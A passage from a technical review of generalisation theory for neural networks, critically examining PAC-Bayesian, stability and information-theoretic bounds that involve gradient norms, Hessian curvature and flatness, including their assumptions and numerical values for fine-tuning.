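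Average sharpness has no first-order gradient term, so the term ρ‖∇L‖ in Theorem 1 of *PACE* appears only because the proof replaces the average with a maximum.

The last step of the proof bounds the trained network's population loss by the noisy network's average population loss. For this, Foret and colleagues assume that Gaussian noise doesn't lower the population loss at the trained weights w on average. For small noise, this means that the total curvature of the population loss at w isn't negative. That holds near a minimum of the population loss, but training finds a minimum of the training loss. If the population loss near w looked like 0.5 − u² in some direction u and were level in all others, noise would lower it and the theorem wouldn't apply. Foret and colleagues expect the assumption to hold for the final solution of training, but say that it need not hold for arbitrary weights.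 The theorem states the assumption for noise of size ρ on each weight, while the proof needs it at about ρ/√k, where k is the number of weights. For a million weights, that is a thousand times smaller.

### Gradients with respect to the input

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the bounds above don't apply to it directly. *On the Importance of Gradient Norm in PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Gat, Adi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the limit on the loss with limits on its average and on the average size of its gradient. The proof relies on a log-Sobolev inequality, which uses the average squared slope of a function of Gaussian variables to bound how unevenly the function's values are spread. A function with gentle slopes rarely takes extreme values. The inequality therefore bounds the average of e^φ under the prior even though the loss has no upper limit.

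Their theorem supposes that, for every setting of the weights, the average loss is at most b and the average squared length of its gradient is at most g. For t up to 1,

average population loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + (KL(Q, P) + log(1/δ))/(tn) + (t/2) · e^b · g · s²

where s² is the variance of the inputs. The gradient here is with respect to the input x, so it measures how much the loss changes when, say, a pixel changes. *On the generalization of bayesian deep nets for multi-class classification* (2020) uses the same gradient.

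The first layer links input gradients to weight gradients. If that layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W, then the input gradient is at most ‖W‖/‖x‖ times the length of the single-example gradient for W, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. Small weight gradients therefore imply small input gradients unless ‖W‖/‖x‖ is large. Small input gradients don't imply small weight gradients, because W = 0 makes the input gradient zero whatever the weight gradient is.

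The theorem has two other conditions. The inputs in each class must follow a Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates, and for every α in the range the proof uses, the average of e^(−αℓ), where ℓ is the loss, must be the same for every class. Gat and colleagues checked the second condition on ten architectures and found a standard deviation of at most 0.022 around a mean loss of 4.605. But 4.605 is the natural logarithm of 100, which is the loss of a network that guesses uniformly among 100 classes, so the check seems to have used networks that hadn't learned anything.

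Since limits that hold for every setting of the weights are unrealistic, a second version of the theorem lets b and g vary with the weights and averages over the prior. The gradients in it belong to networks drawn at random before training, so training a network to have smaller gradients doesn't change the gradient term. *A PAC-Bayesian Link Between Generalisation and Flat Minima* (Haddouche, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) points out that these gradients have no apparent reason to be small and can't be linked to flat minima.

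With t = 1 and a prior variance of 0.01, Gat and colleagues report bounds of 0.04 for a three-layer network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.05 for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes). Earlier bounds ranged from 0.41 to 3.36 on MNIST and from 4.81 to 8.37 on CIFAR-10. The value of 0.05 is hard to accept as a bound on the population loss. A wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, so a loss of 0.05 would mean an error rate of at most about 7 per cent, and small convolutional networks usually make several times as many errors on CIFAR-10. It makes more sense as a bound on the gap. It is also estimated from a sample, which can miss the rare large values that heavily influence an average of exponentials.

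### Gradients with respect to the weights

Haddouche and colleagues put weight gradients into the bound. Their main tool is the Poincaré inequality, which a distribution Q satisfies with constant c if, for every smooth function f,

variance of f under Q ≤ c · average of ‖∇f‖² under Q

So a function whose gradient is small where Q puts most of its probability has small variance under Q. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, c equals σ², regardless of the number of weights in the network. The log-Sobolev inequality is a stronger condition, with constant 2σ² for the same noise.

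Their proof starts from a bound that contains the average squared loss under Q, which is the variance of the loss plus the square of its mean. The Poincaré inequality limits the variance. For the mean they assume that, averaged over new examples, the square of the loss under Q is at most a constant C times the loss itself. That part then moves to the left-hand side, and for t below 2/C the result, their Theorem 6, is

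average population loss under Q ≤ [average training loss under Q + (KL(Q, P) + log(1/δ))/(tn)] / (1 − tC/2) + (t · c/(2 − tC)) · S

Here S is the squared length of the single-example weight gradients, averaged over new examples and over weights drawn from Q. S can be large even when the loss gradient is zero, so it differs from the squared length of that gradient.

S cannot be computed from the training data, so Theorem 8 replaces it with the average over training examples. The bound then includes twice the training loss. The theorem also requires that the gradients change smoothly with the weights and that their squared lengths satisfy a condition like the one on the loss.

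To examine the condition on C, Haddouche and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), with posterior noise of σ = 0.0001. C fell from about 0.55 to about 0.45 during training. They used a bounded loss, which always satisfies the condition when C equals the loss's upper limit, so they measured how small C is but didn't test whether the condition holds for unbounded losses.

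They didn't report a value for the bound. At σ = 0.0001, the gradient term is negligible for ordinary gradients because it has a factor of σ² = 10⁻⁸. But if the prior has the same width, the KL divergence is 50 million times the squared distance, which is about 833 per example with MNIST's 60,000 training examples and a distance of 1. A wider prior would help, because this network has only about 7,800 weights. The best width gives a KL divergence of about 37,000, which adds about 0.55 to the bound with t = 1/C and C = 0.45. This KL divergence still grows with the number of weights, so the theorem removes the dimension only from the gradient term.

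For one special posterior, the loss gradient controls the KL divergence too. The Gibbs posterior multiplies the prior density by e^(−γL(w)), so it favours weights with low training loss, more strongly for larger γ. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the prior is a Gaussian with standard deviation s, Theorem 11 gives

average population loss under Q ≤ 2 · [average training loss under Q + (γ²s²/(2n)) · average of ‖∇L‖² under Q + log(1/δ)/n]

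This ‖∇L‖ is the weight gradient norm in the strict sense, which makes the theorem the closest rigorous counterpart to the claim in *PACE*. What does a small gradient mean here? Suppose that the loss is quadratic with no negative curvature. At the most likely weights, the pull of the loss balances the pull of the prior, so the gradient there has length d/(γs²), where d is the distance to the prior's centre. Random movement around that point adds at most the trace divided by γ to the average squared gradient. The gradient term is therefore at most

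(d²/(2s²) + γs² · trace/2)/n

The first part is the usual distance term and the second is total curvature. With s = 0.1, d = 1, γ = n = 1,000 and a trace of 2, they sum to 0.06, which the theorem doubles to 0.12. With a trace of 3,629, the lowest that Zhang and colleagues measured under ordinary training, the doubled sum is about 36. Ordinary fine-tuning also doesn't draw weights from a Gibbs posterior, so the theorem doesn't cover a network trained in the usual way that turns out to have a small gradient.

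Theorem 14 does cover a single network. It replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other and stays finite when Q is a single point. If the prior is also a single point, the pre-trained weights w₀, the idea reduces to a Taylor expansion. Suppose that the slope of the generalisation gap changes by at most G per unit of distance, and that all allowed weights lie within a region of diameter D. Then

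gap at w ≤ gap at w₀ + D · ‖∇(population loss) − ∇L‖ + (G/2) · ‖w − w₀‖²

where both gradients are taken at w. The gap at w₀ is small because w₀ doesn't depend on the new data. The gradient term, however, is the difference between the population and training gradients. When a network fits its training data exactly, ∇L is zero and the full population gradient remains, so making the training gradient smaller doesn't necessarily help. Haddouche and colleagues say that it is unclear whether this bound goes to zero as n grows.

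### Bounds for fine-tuning

A natural prior for fine-tuning is a Gaussian centred on the pre-trained weights, because they exist before anyone sees the new data. The KL divergence then depends on how far fine-tuning moved the weights rather than on their norm. Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, combine this distance with curvature.

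The simplest case is a single direction with curvature h, along which fine-tuning has moved the weights by d. Noise of variance σ² raises the loss by ½σ²h, and the KL divergence contributes d²/(2σ²n). Their sum is smallest at σ² = d/√(nh), where it equals d√(h/n). With d = 1 and n = 1,000 examples, this is 0.045 for a curvature of 2 and 0.32 for a curvature of 100.

For a whole network, their Theorem 2.1 is

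population loss ≤ (1 + ε)L(w) + (1 + ε) · √(C/n) · Σᵢ √Hᵢ + ξ

where C is now the upper limit on the loss, ε is a small constant and ξ is a remainder that shrinks as n^(−3/4). Hᵢ is the curvature of the loss along the change that fine-tuning made to layer i, multiplied by the squared length of that change, on the example where this is largest. It leaves out directions of negative curvature. The loss gradient doesn't appear.

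The proof has a serious flaw because its prior depends on the training data. It uses the same noise covariance for the prior and the posterior, and chooses that covariance using the fine-tuned weights and the curvature there. Ju and colleagues describe the choice as fixed, but the change in the weights results from training. A short list of widths, like the one in the SAM proof, can't easily fix this dependence, because a full covariance matrix has far more possible values than a single width. The matrix given by their formula also has rank one and in general isn't symmetric, so it isn't a valid covariance matrix for a prior and posterior with different centres.

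The later theorem of Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem. It uses equal noise on all weights and sets σ from two numbers that cover the whole region of allowed weights: r, the largest distance from the pre-trained weights, and α, the largest trace of the Hessian for any allowed weights and any example. The bound is then

population loss ≤ (1 + ε)L(w) + (1 + ε) · √(Cαr²/n) + a remainder of order n^(−3/4)

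The theorems in both papers require second derivatives that change smoothly with the weights. This excludes ReLU networks, including the standard ResNets used in most of the papers' experiments.

Ju and colleagues computed their bound as 2.26 on CIFAR-10 and 7.23 on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-50, and as 3.83 and 9.71 on two sentence-classification tasks for the language model BERT. The image-task values are far smaller than those from six older bounds, which ranged from about 10⁶ to 10⁶⁹. But all four values exceed 1, so they are vacuous as limits on an error rate. Uniform guessing has a cross-entropy of 2.30 on CIFAR-10, 4.61 on CIFAR-100 and 0.69 on the two-class sentence tasks. Only the CIFAR-10 bound is lower than the value for guessing, by 0.04, and that is before adding the training loss. The calculation also took the maximum in Hᵢ over the training and test sets together, so it isn't a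 guarantee from training data alone.

Zhang and colleagues call their bound "non-vacuous" and explain that they mean it matches the scale of the gaps they observed. That is a weaker claim than the usual one. Their measured traces allow a rough check of √(Cαr²/n), taking C = 1 and using the trace at the final weights in place of the larger α:

| Fine-tuning dataset | Training examples | Trace after ordinary training | Bound on the gap at distance r |
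|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 4,128 | 0.30r |
| Aircraft | 3,334 | 5,471 | 1.28r |
| Retina | 1,396 | 28,607 | 4.53r |

On CIFAR-10, the bound can be informative if the weights move less than about 3 from their pre-trained values, but on the retina images they would have to stay within about 0.2. The bound is therefore weakest on the smallest dataset, where overfitting is the greatest concern. These estimates also leave out the remainder, which in the proof includes a term proportional to σ²√(k/n), where k is the number of weights. The order-of-magnitude notation hides this dependence on k.

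The theory still led Zhang and colleagues to a useful training method. They compute one gradient with noise added to the weights and another with the same noise subtracted, then average the two, so that the first-order terms cancel and mostly the curvature penalty remains. Compared with ordinary training and three forms of sharpness-aware minimisation, this method gave the lowest Hessian trace on all six datasets and the highest test accuracy on five. On the sixth, Caltech-256, ordinary training had the highest trace but also the highest accuracy, 80.0 per cent against 78.1 per cent for the new method.

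### Randomised models and deployed networks

The average under Q describes a system that adds new random noise to its weights before each prediction, but people normally deploy one network with fixed weights. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) makes the same distinction between the original PAC-Bayesian bound, for a stochastic classifier, and a rearranged bound for a deterministic one.

| Result | Gradient or curvature term | What the guarantee covers |
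|---|---|---|
| Foret and colleagues | Worst-case sharpness of the training loss | The trained network, if noise doesn't lower its population loss |
| Gat and colleagues | Input gradients, averaged over the prior | A randomised network |
| Haddouche and colleagues, Theorems 6 and 8 | Single-example weight gradients, averaged over Q | A randomised network |
| Haddouche and colleagues, Theorem 11 | Loss gradient, averaged over a Gibbs posterior | A randomised network |
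| Haddouche and colleagues, Theorem 14 | Difference between population and training gradients | The trained network, or a randomised one |
| Ju and colleagues | Curvature along the change made by fine-tuning | The trained network, but the proof is flawed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Trace of the Hessian times squared distance | The trained network |

Zhang and colleagues bound the population loss of the trained network itself without assuming that noise raises it. They show that the Hessians of the population loss and the training loss are close when n is large enough, so noise changes both losses by similar amounts, and these changes mostly cancel in the bound.

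*On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes* (Biggs and Guedj, 2022) gives a general way to remove the randomness from a classifier's bound using margins, the amounts by which the correct class's score exceeds the others. The method works when the noisy network's predictions stay close to some fixed value.

For the claim about fine-tuning, this leaves only the repaired version of Theorem 1 in *PACE*, which bounds the loss of a deployed network using the length of that network's own training-loss gradient. It uses the same assumption about noise as Foret and colleagues, and its gradient term comes from the step that replaced the average with the worst case.

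## Theorems that follow the training run step by step

The bounds so far depend mostly on the final weights. Other theorems bound the generalisation gap using the path the weights took during training. Gradients appear directly in these bounds because each step of gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate times a gradient. If one training example's gradient stays small throughout the run, that example can't have moved the weights far, and the network would be almost the same without it.

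### Two runs that differ in one example

A training method is algorithmically stable if replacing one training example barely changes the network it produces. More exactly, it has stability ε if replacing any one example in any dataset changes the trained network's expected loss on any given example by at most ε.

Swapping one training example shows why stability limits the generalisation gap. Network A is trained on a dataset containing the example z, and network B on the same dataset with z replaced by a new example z′. Both examples come from the same source, so on average A's loss on z equals B's loss on z′. A was not trained on z′, so its loss on z′ averages to its population loss. Stability means that the two networks' losses on z′ differ by at most ε. So on average, A's training loss and population loss also differ by at most ε.

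Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, computed ε for stochastic gradient descent, which picks a random example at each step and moves the weights against that example's gradient. They assume that the loss on each example is convex, meaning that its curvature is never negative, and that the curvature is at most β. They also assume that no single-example gradient is longer than L, for any example and any weights. (L(w) is still the training loss.)

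Two runs of the method start from the same weights and use the same random picks, but their datasets differ in one example. Let δₜ be the distance between the two runs' weights after t steps.

With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick an example that the datasets share. If the weights are v in one run and w in the other, the squared distance after a step with learning rate η is

‖v − w‖² − 2η⟨∇ℓ(v) − ∇ℓ(w), v − w⟩ + η²‖∇ℓ(v) − ∇ℓ(w)‖²

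For a convex loss with curvature at most β, the inner product in the middle is at least ‖∇ℓ(v) − ∇ℓ(w)‖²/β, so the distance can't grow if η ≤ 2/β.

With probability 1/n, the runs pick the example that differs. The two gradients may point in opposite directions, and each moves its weights by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL. Averaging over the two cases gives

E δₜ₊₁ ≤ E δₜ + 2ηₜL/n

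The runs start at the same point, so after T steps the expected distance is at most (2L/n) Σ ηₜ. The loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, which gives

expected gap ≤ (2L²/n) Σ ηₜ

With 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 on 1,000 examples, the learning rates add up to 10, so the bound is 0.02 when L = 1 and 0.005 when L = 0.5. Halving the gradients cuts the bound to a quarter because L enters twice, first in how far one example can move the weights and then in how much that movement changes the loss.

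Hardt and colleagues point out that gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, caps L. But it caps only the first use of L, which limits how far each step moves the weights. The loss around the final weights can be as steep as before, so clipping at 0.5 when the true cap is 1 would give a bound of 0.01, not 0.005. Even the 0.01 bound needs a new proof, because two runs that take clipped steps on the same convex loss can move apart.

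Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound. If the method uses weight decay of strength γ and keeps the weights inside a fixed ball, the bound becomes 2L²/(γn), regardless of the number of steps.

### Few steps and small learning rates

The weights can travel at most L times the sum of the learning rates, so the bound is 2L/n times that distance. This suits fine-tuning, which usually takes few steps at small rates from a good starting point. Using batches doesn't change the result, because with b examples per step the differing example turns up b times as often but contributes 1/b as much to each gradient. For example, three passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 10 take 300 steps, so with a learning rate of 0.01 and L = 1 the bound is 0.006.

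The stability bound is zero for a run of zero steps, but the network still has to fit the new task. Hardt and colleagues therefore add the stability bound to a bound on how far training is from the lowest training loss, and choose the learning rate to balance the two. For example, one pass over the data at a rate of 1/√n gives a gap of at most 2L²/√n, or 0.063 for 1,000 examples and L = 1.

Training only a new final linear layer on cross-entropy, with the pre-trained network frozen, is a common kind of fine-tuning that meets the assumptions exactly. The loss is convex in the trained weights. If the feature vectors have length at most 1, L is at most √2 and β at most ½, so the bound for the 1,000-step run above is 0.04. LoRA doesn't meet the assumptions, because its loss depends on the product BA, and a product of weights can give negative curvature, as in the two-weight model.

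The theorem doesn't quite support the advice to make the final loss gradient small. L caps the gradient's length over all weights and all possible examples, so two networks trained under the same L have the same bound even if one ends with a much longer gradient. The optimiser also matters. Language-model fine-tuning usually uses Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running average of its size, so halving every gradient leaves the steps about as long as before. Plain momentum is easier to analyse, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends the stability approach to it.

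### What non-convexity costs

Along a direction with curvature −h, a gradient step multiplies the distance between two runs by 1 + ηh. If every step could do this at the maximum curvature β, the bound would become

(2L²/(nβ)) · ((1 + ηβ)^T − 1)

With β = 1 and the same 1,000 steps, the factor 1.01^1000 is about 21,000 and the bound rises from 0.02 to 42.

To avoid this explosion, Hardt and colleagues make the learning rates shrink, with ηₜ at most c/t, and take a loss between 0 and 1. The two runs are identical until they reach the differing example. The chance of that happening in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and the loss then differs by at most 1. If it happens later, the rates are already small and the runs have little room to separate. With q = βc, the best choice of t₀ gives

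expected gap ≤ ((1 + 1/q)/(n − 1)) · (2cL²)^(1/(q+1)) · T^(q/(q+1))

For c = 1, 1,000 steps and 1,000 examples, the bounds are:

| Loss | Bound at L = 1 | Bound at L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, β at most 2 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Non-convex, β = 1 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| Non-convex, β = 10 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Non-convex, β = 100 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The bounds in the last row are nearly vacuous, and smaller gradients do little to lower them. Halving L lowers the convex bound by 75 per cent, but the non-convex one by only 12 per cent at β = 10 and about 1 per cent at β = 100. A smaller c lowers the bound but also shrinks the learning rates. With β = 100 and c = 0.01, the bound is 0.009, but the learning rates add up to only 0.075 over the whole run, so the weights can hardly move.

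### Adding noise to every step

When a loss is non-convex, the weights may pass close to a ridge between two valleys during training. Replacing one training example can then send the run into the other valley, so the two runs end far apart. *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2017) calls this "fence-sitting". The paper studies stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to the weights at every step. Near the ridge, the valley each run enters depends on the noise, and replacing one example barely changes the probabilities. Stability then requires only that the two runs have similar probability distributions over the final weights. The paper's stability bound grows with the square root of the summed learning rates, with no exponential factor.

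Li, Luo and Qiao worked out a version that uses the actual gradients in place of L. Suppose that each step uses the full training set and adds noise of standard deviation σₜ to every weight. Now replace one example z with a blank one whose loss is always zero. From the same current weights, both runs move to a random point drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σₜ, and the centres of the two Gaussians are ηₜ‖∇ℓ(w, z)‖/n apart. The KL divergence between them is then

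ηₜ²‖∇ℓ(w, z)‖² / (2σₜ²n²)

The divergences of successive steps add up, and the total limits how different the final weights can be. For a loss between 0 and C, Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, obtain

expected gap ≤ (2C/n) · √( E Σₜ (ηₜ²/σₜ²) · (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ℓ(wₜ₋₁, zᵢ)‖² )

The inner sum is the mean squared length of the single-example gradients at each step. The formula doesn't require a limit on curvature or depend on the number of weights, but the bound is small only if the noise is large. In the paper's experiments, σₜ was 0.2 times the learning rate, which makes the bound 10/n times the square root of the summed squared gradients for a loss between 0 and 1. For 1,000 steps and 1,000 examples, the bound is 0.32 with gradients of length 1 and 0.16 with gradients of length 0.5. With a tenth of the noise, the 0.32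 becomes 3.2.

That amount of noise isn't small for a large network. In a network with 200,000 weights, noise of 0.2η per weight has a total length of about 89η, while the gradient step has length η when the loss gradient has length 1.

Li and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits and replaced various fractions of the labels with random ones. With more random labels, both the generalisation gap and the bound were much larger, and the two followed similar curves during training. The sum of squared gradients was also much higher, because the network has to work through many large, conflicting gradients to memorise random labels. The bound was still well above the true gap. Li and colleagues also report a non-vacuous bound on all 60,000 digits with correct labels, for a run stopped at 90 per cent training accuracy. Their theorem for mini-batches has a larger constant (8.12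 in place of 2√2) and requires a learning rate of at most σₜ/(20L), so it again depends on the worst-case cap L.

In the formula above, the timing of the gradients doesn't matter, apart from the weighting by ηₜ²/σₜ². It does matter in a second, PAC-Bayesian bound by Mou and colleagues. With weight decay, each step's squared gradient counts for exponentially less as training goes on, so gradients near the end matter most. If each step uses the full training set, the gradient terms in this bound are squared weight gradient norms in the strict sense. This bound comes closer to the claim about fine-tuning, but it applies only to noisy training and shrinks as 1/√n rather than 1/n.

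### Noise that exists only in the proof

People rarely train with SGLD because the noise makes it harder to fit the data. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) analyses ordinary stochastic gradient descent by adding noise only in the proof. It starts from the mutual information I between the training data and the final weights, which measures how much the weights reveal about the examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most √(I/(2n)). Without noise, I can be infinite, since exact weights can encode the whole dataset. The paper therefore bounds I for a copy of the run that uses the original run's gradients but adds noise to the weights, then accounts for the difference between the noisy final weights and the real ones.

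Negrea and colleagues had already used mutual information for SGLD in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (2019). According to Neu and colleagues, they replaced the worst-case cap L with a data-dependent quantity that is often orders of magnitude smaller.

The bound for ordinary training depends on three quantities. The first is the spread of the batch gradients around the population gradient, summed over the run. The second is how much the population gradient changes when noise moves the weights. The third is how much noise changes the loss at the final weights, which is less when the loss is flat there. More noise makes the first smaller and the third larger.

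Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, removed the second ingredient and found the best amount of noise. Let Vₜ be the mean squared distance of the batch gradients from their average at step t. If each step adds noise of variance σ² per weight, the information part of the bound is at most √(Σ ηₜ²Vₜ/(4nσ²)). By the end, the noise has raised the training loss by about ½σ²T times the trace of the Hessian. Minimising the sum over σ gives

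expected gap ≤ (3/2) · [ (T/(4n)) · (Σₜ ηₜ²Vₜ) · trace of H ]^(1/3)

The bound holds for ordinary training if noise doesn't lower the population loss at the final weights, which Foret and colleagues also assume. It's one of the few bounds that include both gradients during training and curvature at the end. With 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 examples, V = 1 and a trace of 2, the bound equals 0.55, and halving the gradients lowers it to 0.35. With the trace of 3,629 from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it is 6.7. Because of the cube root, halving the bound takes eight times as many examples if the rest stays the same.

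Wang and Mao computed the bound for a small network on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10. On a logarithmic scale, it followed the gap closely as they changed the width and the fraction of random labels. They also found that, with noisy labels, the spread of the gradients fell while the network learned the general pattern, rose as it began to memorise wrong labels, and fell again once it had memorised them. By the end the spread was small even though the network had badly overfitted, so the final spread is a poor guide to generalisation. The sum over the run still includes the peak.

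They then cut the peak by shortening any gradient that was longer than the one a fixed number of steps earlier. With a fifth of the MNIST labels replaced at random in both the training and test sets, the network kept a test accuracy of about 80 per cent, close to the best possible figure of about 82 per cent. This is evidence that limiting gradients during training can prevent memorisation, in a case where wrong labels cause the large gradients.

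Neu and colleagues acknowledge that the learning rates must be fixed in advance, that their bound grows with the number of weights, and that it improves with larger batches although large batches often generalise worse in practice. The rates it gives are also far from the best known for convex problems, and *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) examines that weakness. *Generalization Bounds for Gradient Methods via Discrete and Continuous Prior* (2022) proves non-vacuous bounds that hold with high probability, but for modified versions of gradient descent.

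Another route uses only the randomness of the starting weights. Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, treat the distribution of starting weights as the prior and follow how training squeezes it. Their bound adds up the trace of the Hessian along the run, and for a single weight this sum equals

log(length of the first gradient / length of the last gradient)

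A smaller final gradient makes this bound worse. Shrinking the gradient a thousandfold adds about 6.9 per weight, or about 1.4 million for 200,000 weights of equal curvature, and the bound divides this total by the number of examples. The bound gets worse because training to convergence brings all the nearby starting points to one point, and a PAC-Bayesian bound becomes infinite when the posterior is a single point. The theorem also requires starting weights that are random in every direction, but LoRA starts B at exactly zero.

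### A stability bound for sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes each gradient at a point a distance ρ uphill from the current weights. *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (Sun and Lin, 2026) compares two SAM runs whose datasets differ in one example, much as Hardt and colleagues did for ordinary training. The network is a two-class classifier with one hidden layer, and only that layer's weights are trained. The activation must be smooth, such as tanh or GELU, which rules out ReLU.

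Width takes the place of convexity, because with m hidden units the most negative curvature of the loss is of order 1/√m, so the loss of a very wide network is almost convex. The size of the gradient on each example is also at most a constant times the loss on that example. The drift between the runs therefore depends on the training loss summed over the training steps, and this sum is small if the network fits the data quickly.

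Sun and Lin assume that weights with training loss ε exist within a distance g(ε) of the starting point. After T steps on the full training set, the expected gap is then of order

g(1/T)²/n + 1/T

If a straight line, or its equivalent in many dimensions, separates the classes with some margin, g(1/T) grows only like log T. With T proportional to n, the gap then shrinks as 1/n up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of weights.

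For tanh units, logistic loss, inputs of length at most 1 and T = 1,000, the formulas for the required width give about 37 million hidden units even at the largest possible margin, and 10,000 times as many at a tenth of that margin.

The theorem also requires a radius ρ ≤ 1/(ηT²). With η = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the limit is 0.00001, while practitioners often use a radius of about 0.05, which is 5,000 times larger. A version for SAM with one example per step allows a larger radius, up to the distance between the starting weights and a well-fitting solution, divided by T. But its learning rate has to shrink as 1/T.

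The limit on ρ comes from how the proof treats the uphill move. The two runs may move in different directions, so each step can add an amount proportional to ηρ to the distance between them. Over the run, this adds a term proportional to ηρT to the bound on the gap. At the permitted radius, ηρT is 0.001, but at ρ = 0.05 it would be 5, before multiplying by the constants.

The other term in the bound doesn't contain ρ, so the bound is smallest at ρ = 0, where SAM is ordinary gradient descent. The theorem shows that SAM with a tiny radius is safe for these networks, but not that it generalises better than ordinary gradient descent. Sun and Lin list as a limitation that their bounds do not fully explain why SAM often outperforms ordinary training. They ran no experiments.

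## Small models where flatness can be checked exactly

The theorems so far give upper bounds on the generalisation gap, which leaves open whether flatter networks generalise better. In a small enough model, we can write down different solutions, compute the flatness of each, and compare it with its error on new examples.

### Rescaling the weights

In the model f(x) = a·b·x, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x. The training loss and its gradient are zero at both points, but the trace of the Hessian, a² + b², is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). At a perturbation radius of 0.1, worst-case sharpness is 0.011 at (1, 1) and about 0.5 at (10, 0.1), where a perturbation of that size can set b, and so the output, to zero.

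ReLU networks allow the same rescaling at every hidden unit. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* uses this to prove that, for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the weights can be rescaled to make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the function. Multiplying a layer by α also divides its gradient by α. Measuring flatness by the size of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't distinguish between minima either, because that region is infinitely large for every minimum. In the two-weight model, it is an endless band around the curve ab = 1.

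LoRA adapters can be rescaled in the same way. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the product BA unchanged, but makes the gradient for A ten times larger and the gradient for B ten times smaller. Two adapters can therefore make identical predictions but have very different weight gradient norms.

The objection has limits. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only at minima whose largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η. With η = 0.1 that limit is 20, so a run can't end at (10, 0.1), where the largest eigenvalue is 100. The objection also proves only that sharp minima can generalise, which leaves open whether flat minima always do.

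### Measures that don't change under rescaling

One reply is to multiply the curvature by the size of the weights. *Normalized Flat Minima* derives such a measure from a PAC-Bayesian bound in which each layer has its own noise level σ. For a layer with weights W, let H be the total curvature, the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for W. The noise raises the training loss in proportion to Hσ², and the bound also includes a KL divergence proportional to ‖W‖²/σ². With σ chosen to minimise their sum, that sum is proportional to ‖W‖√H, and the measure adds up ‖W‖√H over the layers. In the two-weight model the measure equals |a||b| + |b||a| = 2|ab|, which is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

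Rescaling a single unit can still change this measure, so the paper's final version of it gives each row and column of a weight matrix its own noise level. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with various fractions of random labels, this version had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.71 for the Hessian trace.

A more ambitious measure of sharpness is meant to stay the same under any smooth change of coordinates. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) define it as the trace of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian and G is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to each weight. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones, then at a minimum G becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹ and H becomes J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹. G⁻¹H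 therefore becomes JG⁻¹HJ⁻¹, which has the same trace.

The definition requires G to be invertible, but the rescaling symmetry makes it singular. In the two-weight model, if the output is the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, G has b² and a² on the diagonal and ab off it, so its determinant is zero. Dropping the direction that doesn't change the function gives a sharpness of 1 at both points. But with squared loss, when the network fits the training data perfectly, H is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training examples, and G is the same matrix if it is averaged over the training inputs. The trace is then the number of independent directions among the output gradients, so the modified measure doesn't distinguish perfect fits by their curvature.

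Ahmed and colleagues used cross-entropy, for which G and H generally differ, and estimated only their diagonals. On MNIST, their new measure was about 500 times the ordinary Hessian trace at every batch size, so it added almost no information. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate that gave the lowest sharpness, about 95,000, also gave the worst test accuracy, 61 per cent. The learning rate that gave the best accuracy, 81 per cent, gave a sharpness of about 386,000. They attribute the poor result to unstable training at the largest learning rate. Their generalisation bound has the sharpness in the denominator, so it gets worse as the minimum gets flatter, although they describe it as showing the opposite.

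An invariant measure gives equivalent sets of weights the same score, which resolves the rescaling objection. It may still rank networks that compute different functions in the wrong order.

### Where flat solutions generalise

Low-rank matrix recovery is the clearest example of flat solutions generalising. The task is to reconstruct a large matrix, known to have low rank, from a few measurements. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) cites a proof by Ding and colleagues that the flattest solutions to this problem generalise, along with similar results for other simplified linear models.

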